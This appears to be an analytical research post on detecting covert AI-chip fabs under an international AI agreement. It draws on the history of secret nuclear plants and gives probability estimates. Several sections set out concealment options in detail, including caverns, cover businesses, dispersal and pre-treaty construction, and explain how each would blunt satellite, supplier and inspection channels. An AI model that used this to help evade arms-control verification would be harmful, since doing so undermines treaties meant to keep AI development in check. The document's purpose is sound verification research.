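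The cleanroom is also only part of the site. *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision*, by the fab builder Exyte, describes one of the company's European projects, which had a 22,000-square-metre cleanroom and a 40,000-square-metre utilities building. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes fabs with four levels, three of which only support the cleanroom.

Suppliers are the biggest difference between hiding a fab and hiding a centrifuge plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists purchases that might reveal a secret centrifuge plant, including special steel and aluminium, bearings, magnets, oils and precision machine tools. Firms in many countries sell these, and a state with a good engineering industry could make some of them itself. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation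 Emperor Has No Clothes* concludes that if states can now build centrifuges secretly on their own, technology controls will not be enough and governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. States are a long way from being able to do the same with fabs, although China is getting closer as it develops its own chipmaking machines.

A fab's electricity use is closer to that of the old gaseous diffusion plants than to that of a centrifuge plant. Bernstein considered diffusion plants good targets for thermal imaging because they were enormous and used about 2,400 kWh per separative work unit, ten times as much as centrifuges. At that rate, and at 5,000 units per bomb, a diffusion plant running on the small fab's electricity could make enough uranium for ten bombs a year.

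A fab's output is also harder to hide than the centrifuge plant's. A year's uranium from the plant weighs 25 kilograms and would fit in a briefcase. Chips are useful only when they are running, and Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The small fab's 1.8 million chips a year would therefore need 2.3 gigawatts, more than 160 times what the fab itself uses. This would constrain a state that wanted a large computing advantage, but not one that only wanted to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. One day's production would be enough for that, and those chips would need only about 6 megawatts.

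People looking for a secret fab would have more time than nuclear inspectors do at a large declared plant. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser) calculates that a single unit with an eighth of a commercial enrichment plant's capacity could, once reconfigured, make 17 bombs' worth of uranium a month. A new fab takes many months to produce its first good chips.

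Someone hiding a fab would have two advantages that Iran and Syria lacked. An industrial country has thousands of factories with clean halls, cooling towers or gas tanks, while very few buildings anywhere hold centrifuges or a reactor. Chipmaking also leaves no trace as distinctive as uranium. Inspectors found enriched particles at an Iranian workshop where Iran had denied using uranium, and processed uranium at Al Kibar after Syria had demolished the reactor. Copper and fluoride in the drains of an emptied fab would show only that somebody had made electronics there. The building would be better evidence, because its stiff, perforated floor would be hard to explain in a warehouse and hard to remove without anyone noticing.

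### Inside a mountain

One company, ESPROS Photonics, has built a chip plant underground, openly and to save money. Its *Sargans gets new microchip plant* (2007) announced a 120-million-franc factory in the Swiss Alps, with construction to start that November. *Underground chip factory*, by the plant's designer, Amberg Engineering, describes a main cavern 18 metres high, 18 wide and 100 long, and calls the plant unique in the world. Hewett (2011), in *Made in Switzerland...inside a mountain*, reports that it has a 2,700-square-metre cleanroom. Solid rock spared the company the usual expense of isolating its lithography from vibration, the air stayed at 14 degrees all year, and selling the excavated rock brought in a seven-figure sum.

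The ESPROS fab is good evidence that a cleanroom can work inside a mountain, but weak evidence about a modern production line. ESPROS based its chips on a 150-nanometre process, far older than anything useful for AI. In 2011 it was still buying processed wafers from another manufacturer and hoped to have the mountain fab fully working in two years, about six years after construction was due to start. Amberg also mentions difficult geology, thin rock cover in places, and the detailed planning needed for ventilation, supplies and escape routes.

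An AI-chip fab hidden underground would need a much bigger hole. A hall of 10,000 square metres would be enough for the small plant's cleanroom at the upper estimate, and at 15 metres high it would have a volume of 150,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up about 50% more space once it is broken, so the builders would have to move about 225,000 cubic metres, or nearly 19,000 loads in trucks that carry 12 cubic metres each.

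| | Solid rock | Loose rock | Truckloads | Loads a day over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall the size of Fordow's | 18,000 m³ | 27,000 m³ | 2,250 | 3 |
| Main Swiss cavern | 32,400 m³ | 48,600 m³ | 4,050 | 6 |
| Small fab | 150,000 m³ | 225,000 m³ | 18,750 | 26 |
| Large fab | 1.5 million m³ | 2.25 million m³ | 187,500 | 257 |

At the lower estimate of cleanroom area, the small plant would produce 7,500 loads of rock. But these figures leave out access tunnels and utilities. If its utilities took up the same proportion of space as in Exyte's project, the small plant would need another 18,000 square metres of floor, and putting that underground would add more than 100,000 cubic metres of rock. The small plant's rock, piled 10 metres high beside the entrance, would cover more than two hectares. A quarry or mine would explain the rock, and the owner could sell it to builders, as the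 Swiss company did.

Digging would also delay production. SEMI describes three phases of fab construction: building the shell, fitting the pipes and wiring, and installing the machines. A cavern replaces only the shell, and the steel, pipes and machines then have to go in through the tunnels.

Traffic can reveal when the digging starts. Defense One (2021) reports that Stanford analysts used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of the new centrifuge assembly hall near Natanz. They dated the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and found nine times as many vehicles over the next three months. They already knew where to look, because Iran had announced the hall.

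Instruments that detect the digging itself work best at close range. Seismometers within some tens of kilometres could record the several hundred explosions needed to blast out the small plant's hall, but quarries and mines set off similar blasts. Scher and Thiergart warn that even when geophysical instruments find a tunnel, they may not reveal what it is for. A cavity the size of the small plant's hall, 80 metres down, would weaken gravity directly above it by about 0.3 milligals, dozens of times the smallest change a portable gravimeter can measure. A kilometre away, the change would be too small to detect, so a gravimeter would help an inspector on the mountain but not anyone outside the country.

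Heat and air would be problems for as long as the plant ran. If the hall were 8 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock, the rock would be absorbing only about 60 kilowatts after a year, less than half a percent of the small plant's heat. The rest would have to leave through cooling towers or a river. According to *Uranium Signatures*, far-infrared sensors could detect a rise of about 0.1 degrees in a modest-sized river. The small plant would cause that rise in a river flowing at 33 cubic metres a second, about half the average flow of the Thames.

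The small plant would also need very roughly 100 cubic metres of fresh air a second to replace what its machines exhaust. With air moving at 10 metres a second, that takes an intake shaft and an exhaust shaft, each about 3.5 metres across. The exhaust would carry process gases such as NF3. An air sample with several times the normal level of NF3 would be much harder to explain on a mountainside than on an industrial estate, where a display factory could be the source.

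Power is easier to hide than heat. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could run an underground fab without a power line. But a reactor generating 14 megawatts of electricity would give off more than 30 megawatts of waste heat, and the state would have to keep the reactor secret too.

Building a fab inside a mountain mainly helps by hiding the subfab during construction. It also protects the plant from bombs. But the owner first has to dig for months or years at a kind of site that intelligence agencies already watch, as Iran found at Fordow.

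### Inside a known complex

A military base or weapons complex already has guards, fences, power and roads. *Uranium Signatures* lists unexplained security around an industrial site as a possible sign of a secret nuclear plant, but security on a base would need no explanation. According to *What's really inside a secret chips project* (2024), the National Security Agency hired a company in the 1980s to build a highly secret chip plant at its headquarters on the Fort Meade military base in Maryland, because American chipmaking was moving abroad.

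The same article discusses Secure Enclave, a more recent American plan to make military chips in a protected facility. A person familiar with the discussions warned that the government could afford to build such a place only once and would then "get stuck at whatever technology node that is". A hidden fab would have the same problem, since every upgrade would require new machines and specialists. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so a plant that never changed its process could be ten times behind after five years. That would matter less if a treaty had also stopped progress at the declared fabs.

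Analysts photograph known complexes most often. *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, describes an Iranian weapons site that Israel bombed in October 2024. Iran began rebuilding around mid-May 2025, and an image from 20 May shows a black cover over the ruins. The cover hid the work underneath but drew attention to the rebuilding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Construction of New Underground Nuclear Warhead Facility At Warren AFB* reports that a commercial satellite photographed an American nuclear weapons store under construction. The store covers about 8,400 square metres, within the range for the small plant's cleanroom, and will be under earth when finished.

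These examples involve new construction in the open. North Korea avoided notice at Yongbyon by putting centrifuges into an existing factory. A fab's owner would find this harder because an old workshop rarely has a subfab, and supplying 1,500 tonnes of water a day and building a tank yard would change the outside of the site.

A civilian industrial complex would be a better choice if it already had a legal fab or display factory. The neighbour's power use, water use and gas emissions would mask the hidden plant's, and trucks from the same suppliers would already be coming and going. But inspectors would have a reason to visit the legal plant. Baker notes that some nuclear agreements require states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, including ones next to nuclear plants, and let inspectors in. A chip treaty could require the same for the buildings around a fab.

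A state could refuse inspectors entry to a military site on security grounds. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because this would make verification much harder. The same advice applies to fabs, and would be easier for governments to follow before a treaty than after one.

### Behind an ordinary business

An observation helps a searcher only if it is more likely at a hidden fab than at other sites. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely it is. A gas-separation plant beside a registered display factory has a ratio of about one, because any display factory of that size might have such a plant. The same plant beside a tunnel might have a ratio of a hundred. Hiding measures that make a site unusual can therefore help searchers, and the most ordinary disguise may work best.

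The nuclear record gives some support to the idea that a plant is better hidden among other buildings than inside a mountain. American analysts reportedly took about nine years to suspect the hall at Kangson, which stood among other buildings in a suburb of Pyongyang. Fordow, which was built into a mountain, stayed secret from the public for two to three years. The comparison is rough, because North Korea is harder to spy on than Iran.

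Three covers would account for a fab's appearance particularly well, but all of them have weaknesses once an inspector is inside.

| Cover | What it explains from outside | What could expose it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Display factory | Power, water, gases, tanks and stacks | Round 300-millimetre wafers instead of large glass sheets |
| Memory fab | All of these, and deliveries of wafers and most machines | Masks, test results and finished dies with processor circuits |
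| Research line | The same on a smaller scale, with unusual machines and frequent changes | Many more wafers than the research needs |

A display factory would be the easiest of these disguises to disprove, because its machines handle sheets of glass that can be metres wide. To pass an inspection, the owner would have to run a real display line and keep inspectors out of part of the building. A memory fab is a better disguise because it uses many of the same machines as the secret fab. The two differ in the patterns on their masks and in their finished chips, so an inspector who could only walk through the cleanroom might notice nothing wrong. But a treaty like MIRI's would monitor memory fabs too, so the owner would be hiding a forbidden product in a building that inspectors visited regularly.

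A research line is the most awkward case for inspectors, because a state can truthfully declare it. Inspectors would have to check the number of wafers the state declares against records of silicon purchases, lithography exposures and electricity use. Falsifying all of these records consistently would be much harder than falsifying one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how such an inspection might go: an initial tour, a detailed plan, the physical inspection, and a review of the site's records. With a few days' warning, the owner could remove some of the evidence. If each wafer took three months to complete, the small plant would hold about 15,000 unfinished wafers, which would fill 600 boxes of 25 that a few trucks could take away. The machines would be harder to remove, because each has an average of 50 pipe and cable connections, according to Semiconductor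 Digest, and a scanner takes weeks or months to install and adjust. An owner could therefore hide which chips the plant made much more easily than the fact that it made chips.

Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection system, with the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows, has had no known major failures. But inspectors have mostly relied on intelligence tips, and an ordinary disguise works mainly by preventing those tips, so nobody has a reason to ask for an inspection.

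### Several small sites

Centrifuge plants are easy to divide. Fordow was designed to hold about 3,000 machines in 16 cascades, and a state could put each cascade or group of cascades in a different town. The sites would need only occasional deliveries of uranium, and losing one site would not stop the others.

A chip line is much harder to split, because a wafer returns to the same types of machine for every layer. If the scanners stood in one building and the etching machines in another, a wafer with 60 layers would make at least 120 trips between them. At 5,000 wafers a month, with 25 wafers to a carrier, that is 24,000 carrier trips a month, or 800 a day.

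Each trip could also damage the wafers. Suppose that a trip added 0.001 fatal defects per square centimetre, which is less than one per wafer. Then 120 trips would raise a line's defect density from 0.085 to about 0.2 per square centimetre. In the simple yield formula used earlier, the share of H100-sized dies that work would fall from 50 percent to 19 percent. Some steps also have to follow each other within minutes or hours, before the resist degrades or a fresh surface oxidises. Chipmakers sometimes move part-finished wafers between plants, but at a few points in the process where a wait does little harm.

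The alternative is to build several complete lines, each with at least one machine of every type. If the process used 100 types, five plants of 1,000 wafers a month would need at least 500 machines, compared with about 200 for one plant of 5,000. The machines would cost about $2.5 billion instead of $1 billion, and most would stand idle much of the time. The extra cost is greater at the leading edge, where EUV scanners can cost $340 million each, according to the encyclopaedia article *Semiconductor fabrication plant*. Five sites would need at least five scanners instead of two, all from the same company.

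Smaller plants would be harder to recognise from outside. Each of the five would make a fifth of the wafers, and even with idle machines it might draw only 4 or 5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. But each would need its own gas deliveries, waste treatment and round-the-clock specialists, and each would give searchers another chance to find the programme. If each site had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for five years, independently of the others, the chance that all five stayed hidden would be 59 percent. But the risks would not be independent, because the same people and suppliers would serve all the sites, and anyone who found one could follow its engineers and deliveries to the others.

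An AI-chip programme would have to be somewhat dispersed anyway, because it also needs memory and packaging. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output in 2026, even though the company could make millions of processors. It took inspectors in Syria years to establish the purpose of three suspected sites linked to the reactor, which suggests that finding one part of a divided programme does not quickly expose the rest.

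### Before and after an agreement

A fab built before a treaty would escape most checks the treaty could introduce. The owner could buy machines legally, hire openly and build the fab as a commercial project, then leave it off the list of declared plants. Iran gained a similar advantage from Fordow's existing tunnels. A state could also buy machines early and store them, or build a cleanroom for research and change its use later.

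A plant built in the open leaves records that its owner cannot erase. A new treaty body could check each country's first declaration against archived satellite images, like those of Guanlan and Al-Hasakah, and against the toolmakers' delivery records for the previous ten or fifteen years.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea said that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. Chip production leaves no such chemical record, so inspectors would have to check a country's declaration of past production against machine sales, wafer purchases and engineers' memories.

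A fab begun after an agreement would have to evade controls on its machines, staff and site all at once. Building underground would be the worst choice at that stage, because it would add years of digging while searchers were most alert. Converting a legal plant would be faster and need less new construction, but that plant would probably already be under inspection.

The year or two before an agreement would therefore be the most tempting time to cheat, but a government that waited until then would have too little time to build a fab. Even the very large Taiwanese fab that Semiconductor Digest describes took about 20 months to build, and Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) gives three to four years. A plant begun a year before the agreement would still be under construction when inspections started, so such a government would do better to stockpile finished chips.

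The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power when the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, which quotes this estimate, puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The group says it remains very uncertain about covert projects. The small plant could match the median hoard in about ten months of full production if it made equally good chips with a 50 percent yield. A hidden fab would be worth its extra risk mainly to a state that had started years earlier or expected to cheat for years.

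## Estimates of the chance that a hidden fab would be found

A government choosing between a hidden fab and a stockpile of chips would want to know how likely other governments were to find the fab. Most researchers have described this chance in words rather than numbers. The few who give numbers have estimated the chance of hiding chips or data centres, not fabs. The history of secret nuclear plants is a rough substitute, because it shows how many years each one went undetected.

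### Published estimates

Scher and Thiergart give finding unregistered fabs a "High" rating, but the rating describes how soon governments could set up a workable search, so it can't be converted into a probability. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to stay true for some years.

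Most of their paper concerns data centres. They ask how small a hidden site can get before each method of detection stops working.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
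| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign |

The 10 MW line comes from a single test. A program that classifies buildings in satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The small fab, at 14 MW, would be just above the line, but a cooling tower would be weaker evidence of a fab than of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. If every 10 MW data centre has one, finding a tower on a small building multiplies the odds that it is a data centre by about 33. The small fab and its utilities would cover roughly 11,000 to 28,000 square metres. At the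 upper end of that range, a cooling tower would favour a fab over an ordinary building by a factor of only about 2.3.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden data centre could be from the number of AI chips that would remain untraced. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million for any secret cluster. This method would not work for a hidden fab, because its chips would never appear in the count. The nearest equivalent would be a count of chipmaking machines that the toolmakers had sold and nobody could locate.

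The claim that covert fabs are infeasible is also too strong for China. It is convincing for a state with no chip industry, but SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, and a cheat would not need frontier chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a fixed ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One month's output from the small plant, 150,000 chips as good as the H100, could reach the highest of these ceilings in about 80 days.

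The claim matters to their wider argument. They conclude that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins. A hidden fab would keep supplying new chips, so inspectors would have to keep searching.

### The AI Futures Project and its critics

The most detailed attempt to model cheating on an AI agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a course of events in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as "an arms control deal" at the most basic level.

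In their comments on the announcement, the authors describe a secret project that starts with chips diverted before the deal and has no fab of its own. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. When a reader asked why the cheats would need more than ten years to finish work that open projects could have done in one, the authors replied that computing power drives progress and the secret project would have very little of it. They also think other governments would very likely detect a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of what better technology, including lie detectors, would make possible by 2040.

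A hidden fab would weaken the reply about computing power, because the small plant could make 500,000 chips in a little over three months at 50 percent yield. The cheats would still have to hide the chips' electricity use.

According to a passage that a reader quotes from the scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that China would have no reason to try. Victory means both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, so we can infer little from the figure about detection alone. For example, a project with a 60 percent chance of staying hidden and a 15 percent chance of progressing fast enough would have a 9 percent chance of victory.

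The same reader objects that China might gain from cheating even if it did not win, because the agreement would slow the United States down. The objection is partly right, since a state could sign for that reason alone. But it would get the slowdown whether or not it cheated, so the slowdown does not by itself justify the risk of running a secret project.

Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would rather have governments destroy the fabs and the EUV machines. The critic puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70 percent and thinks bombing would very likely follow. The estimate is a guess about espionage in general, with no breakdown by method. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world with vast legal computing power, but might give a large one in a world that had destroyed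 its chip industry. This author, whose team has a model of such secret sites, did not think it obvious which plan would be safer.

The critic also suggests that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. If so, a hoard of chips would wear out during a long agreement, while a hidden fab could make replacements.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's enrichment programme is the clearest case of a programme that went undetected. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began working on several ways of enriching uranium. It relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than the uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few Western analysts were looking for them.

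IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq developed calutrons in other buildings on the same site. It built its main calutron plant at Tarmiyah, north of Baghdad. The plant had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a large military zone. Buried cables brought in electricity from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away, which is about the supply the large fab would need. American intelligence had the best satellites of the time but did not recognise what the electricity was for.

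Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiyah during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing that it was a nuclear plant. After the war an Iraqi engineer defected and described the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks removing parts of the machines while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had hidden the plant's purpose for about five years and its enrichment programme for about nine, and might have hidden both for longer if it had not invaded Kuwait.

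### How long secret nuclear plants lasted

The table gives the number of years until a foreign government recognised what each plant was for. This usually happened before the plant was publicly exposed.

| Plant | Work began | Recognised | Years hidden | What first pointed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiyah, Iraq | Mid-1980s | 1991 | About 5 | A defector, after a war |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000–2001 | 2001–2002 | About 1 | Purchases, then satellite images |
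| Fordow, Iran | 2006–2007 | 2009 | 2–3 | A search of suspected sites, then an undisclosed source |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Contacts between officials |
| Kangson, North Korea | 2001 | 2010 | 9 | Unknown |
| Yongbyon, first enrichment plant | 2009 | 2010 | 1.6 | North Korea showed it to a visitor |

Satellite images helped at most of these sites, but we don't know that images alone started the investigation at any of them. Kangson comes closest, since the United States reportedly noticed the construction first.

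Six plants stayed hidden for a combined total of about 25 years, which gives a rate of 6 / 25, or 0.24 discoveries per year. If the rate is constant, the chance of discovery within t years is 1 − e^(−0.24t).

| Time since construction began | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% |
| 3 years | 51% |
| 5 years | 70% |

At this rate, a plant that took three years to build would have about an even chance of starting production before anyone recognised it. The average operating time across all attempts, including those that failed, would be about two years. The small fab could make about 3.7 million dies in that time.

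Six cases are too few for a precise rate, and the usual 95 percent range runs from 8 to 37 percent a year. North Korea chose to reveal the Yongbyon plant, and excluding that discovery but still counting the plant's years of secrecy lowers the estimate from 21 to 18 percent. Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, because a building is easiest to identify before it has a roof. If analysts miss that stage, as they did at Al Kibar, they may wait years for another chance.

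The table's omission of plants that are still secret matters more. If two such plants exist and each has stayed hidden for ten years, the total rises to 45 years with the same six discoveries, and the yearly chance of discovery falls to 12 percent. Nobody knows whether the number of missing plants is zero, two or five. The concern is reasonable, because a list made in 1990 would have left out Tarmiyah in Iraq, and anyone using it would have been too confident.

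Smuggled AI chips are a more recent example of how much a list of known violations can leave out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases would be a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the top of the range. These proportions do not apply to fabs, because a crate of chips is far easier to hide than a factory.

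A reasonable guess is that the nuclear rate is too low for the large plant and about right for a small plant whose owner already had the machines. A fab gives off stronger signs than a centrifuge plant. But an industrial country has more buildings that could be mistaken for a fab, and Iran, Syria and North Korea were small enough for foreign analysts to concentrate on a few suspicious regions.

### Combining several channels

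Investigators would use several intelligence channels at once, and even weak channels can together raise the chance of finding a hidden fab. Nobody has measured each channel's yearly chance of revealing one, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the chance is 30 percent for supplier records, 25 percent for human sources and intercepted messages together, 20 percent for satellite images, and 10 percent for utility data and air sampling together.

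The fab stays hidden for a year only if all four channels fail. If the channels are independent, the chance of that is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.378, so investigators have a 62 percent chance of finding it within one year. The chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.378³, or 0.054, so they have a 95 percent chance of finding it in that time.

This result assumes that the four channels fail independently. In practice, a capable owner would weaken all of them at once by buying machines before the treaty, staffing the plant from a state company and putting it beside a legal fab. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the owner is this capable, and that such concealment cuts each channel's yearly chance of detection to a fifth. The yearly chances become 6, 5, 4 and 2 percent, and the combined chance of finding the fab within three years falls to 41 percent. The overall chance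 is then 0.7 × 94.6 + 0.3 × 40.7, or about 78 percent.

| Assumption | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| Good concealment for certain | 16% | 41% | 58% |
| 30% chance of good concealment | 48% | 78% | 87% |
| All four channels succeed or fail together | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Rate from the six nuclear plants | 21% | 51% | 70% |

The nuclear record gives lower chances of detection than every invented case except the one where good concealment is certain. This suggests that the invented yearly chances are too high, at least for the kinds of plants governments have hidden so far.

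Adding more channels would help less than the first row implies, because the channels are not independent. At Natanz and Al Kibar, human sources, purchases and satellite images supported one another, and analysts used a tip to choose which images to study. Several channels fail together without such a tip, but they can all succeed within months after one arrives.

The yearly chance of finding a fab also falls as a search goes on. If a fab exists but three years of searching have not found it, its owner is probably good at hiding it. In the mixed case, the chance of good concealment rises from 30 to about 82 percent over those three years, and the chance of finding the fab in the fourth year is about 24 percent, compared with 48 percent in the first.

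A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no fab. Suppose a government initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has one. Three years of searching in the mixed case would miss a real fab 22 percent of the time, so the government's estimate should fall to about 2 percent. At the nuclear rate, it should fall only to about 5 percent. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect intelligence before an agreement begins so that they have some baseline confidence about what rivals own. In this calculation, better intelligence would change the initial 10 percent estimate.

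### False alarms

A search can also flag many more ordinary sites than fabs, even with a test that sounds accurate. Suppose that one hidden fab is among 200 candidate sites, and that a test flags 80 percent of fabs and 5 percent of other sites. On average, the test flags 0.8 fabs and about 10 other sites (199 × 0.05). A flagged site therefore has about a 7 percent chance (0.8 / 10.75) of being the fab.

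The likelihood ratio makes it easier to add further evidence. The test is 80 / 5, or 16, times as likely to flag a fab as another site. Before the test, the odds that any one site is a fab are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 199, which is the same 7 percent probability.

If toolmakers' service records place etching machines at 60 percent of hidden fabs and 3 percent of the other candidates, the likelihood ratio is 20. A site flagged by the test that also appears in those records then has odds of 320 to 199, or a 62 percent chance, of being the fab. Another independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the chance to 94 percent.

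The ratios can be multiplied like this only if the clues are independent. If the original test relied on signs of heavy electricity use, a thermal image would add little, because almost any site that used so much power would look warm. If its ratio were 1.05, it would raise the chance from 7 percent to less than 8 percent. The service records would be better evidence because they come from a different source, but they would be less useful if many of the 200 candidates were display factories that also use etching machines.

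Counting only flagged sites that also appear in the service records would catch 48 percent of hidden fabs, compared with 80 percent for the test alone. If inspectors can visit freely, it may be better to send them to all 11 or so flagged sites, which would give them an 80 percent chance of finding the fab. Each site would have only a 7 percent chance of being the fab, which is weak grounds for an accusation but can be a very good reason for a visit.

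The example assumes that a fab exists. If there is only a 10 percent chance of one, a flagged site has less than a 1 percent chance of being a fab, and service records that agree with the test would raise that chance only to about 14 percent. Having 2,000 candidates instead of 200 has nearly the same effect. An agency that ignored this could make the same mistake as the investigators at Al-Hasakah, who found a striking match between two layouts but didn't allow for how many ordinary factories they might have compared.

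### Whether better AI analysis helps the searcher

Software could help most with work that analysts lack the time to do, such as searching high-resolution images of a whole country. A program could compare many years of images, then check each new building against company registries, tender notices and job advertisements. If it flagged 1 percent of innocent sites instead of 5 percent, the chance that a flagged site was the fab would rise from 7 to 29 percent.

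The owner could use similar software to test a disguise before building it, changing the roof, tanks and exhaust stacks in simulated images until the program no longer recognised a fab. If the disguise halved the share of fabs that the improved test caught, the test would miss 60 percent of them. AI tools could also write the paperwork for a false business or invent work histories for its engineers. If they became good enough at chipmaking to replace some experienced engineers, fewer people could reveal the plant.

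Old satellite images give searchers an advantage, because the owner of a plant built in 2024 cannot test whether software written in 2030 will detect its construction. Owners of new plants are in a better position, especially in a state that controls its own public records. Software also cannot detect what is under a roof, and there are few known AI-chip fabs to train it on. For the next few years, AI will probably be more useful for rechecking old construction than for finding new plants.

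Lie detectors that worked could matter more. The AI Futures Project counts them among the technologies that would make governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project existed. Suppose that 200 of a country's 5,000 experienced engineers work at a hidden fab, and that inspectors interview 50 chosen at random from a complete list. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 50 works at the fab. If the detector caught 90 percent of liars and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people, the inspectors would on average flag about two liars and two or three honest engineers, whose stated jobs they could then check. No existing lie detector is known to be that accurate, and a state could keep its hidden engineers off the list.

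### How much proof a government needs

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should happen next. The answer affects the estimates, because a fab that others suspect but cannot prove exists might keep operating for years. The AI Futures Project's critic who expected spies to uncover a covert project also expected it to be bombed, but intelligence about hidden plants has seldom been clear enough to make the decision to bomb easy.

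A government should act on a suspicion when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. If p is the chance that the site is a fab, B the benefit of acting against a real fab and C the cost of acting against an innocent site, this means

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that finding a secret fab does 50 times as much good as a wasted short inspection does harm. The government should then ask for an inspection whenever the chance that a site is a secret fab is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If bombing an innocent factory does three times as much harm as destroying a real fab does good, an air strike would require a chance above 75 percent. These values are invented, but they show why a site flagged once, with a 7 percent chance of being a secret fab, would justify an inspection but not a strike.

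Governments have tended to require more confidence before taking more serious action, and less when they thought waiting was dangerous. The United States pressed for a visit to Kumchang-ri on suspicion alone, but waited for high confidence before exposing Fordow. Low confidence about a Syrian weapons programme helped persuade President Bush not to bomb Al Kibar, while Israel's government thought waiting was more dangerous than attacking. The false American claims about Iraqi germ-weapons laboratories have made other governments slower to accept American intelligence.

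The wording of a treaty could lower the proof a government needs. If the treaty bans every undeclared fab above a certain size, the government only has to show that the building is a fab. If it bans only undeclared production of AI chips, the government also has to show what the plant makes, which is what analysts were least sure about in Syria.

Refusing an inspection would be weaker evidence of a hidden fab than accusers tend to think. If a state hiding a fab would refuse 90 percent of the time and a state with an ordinary military secret 30 percent of the time, a refusal would raise a 7 percent probability of a hidden fab to about 18 percent. Syria never answered the IAEA's request to visit a building at Al-Hasakah that turned out to be a textile mill.

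Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement could collapse if the United States and China each came to believe that the other was hiding facilities. Routine inspections would reduce that danger. If the treaty let inspectors choose 20 of the 200 candidate sites at random every year, a visit would not imply an accusation, and the inspectors would have a 27 percent chance of reaching the hidden fab within three years, even with no evidence pointing to a particular site.
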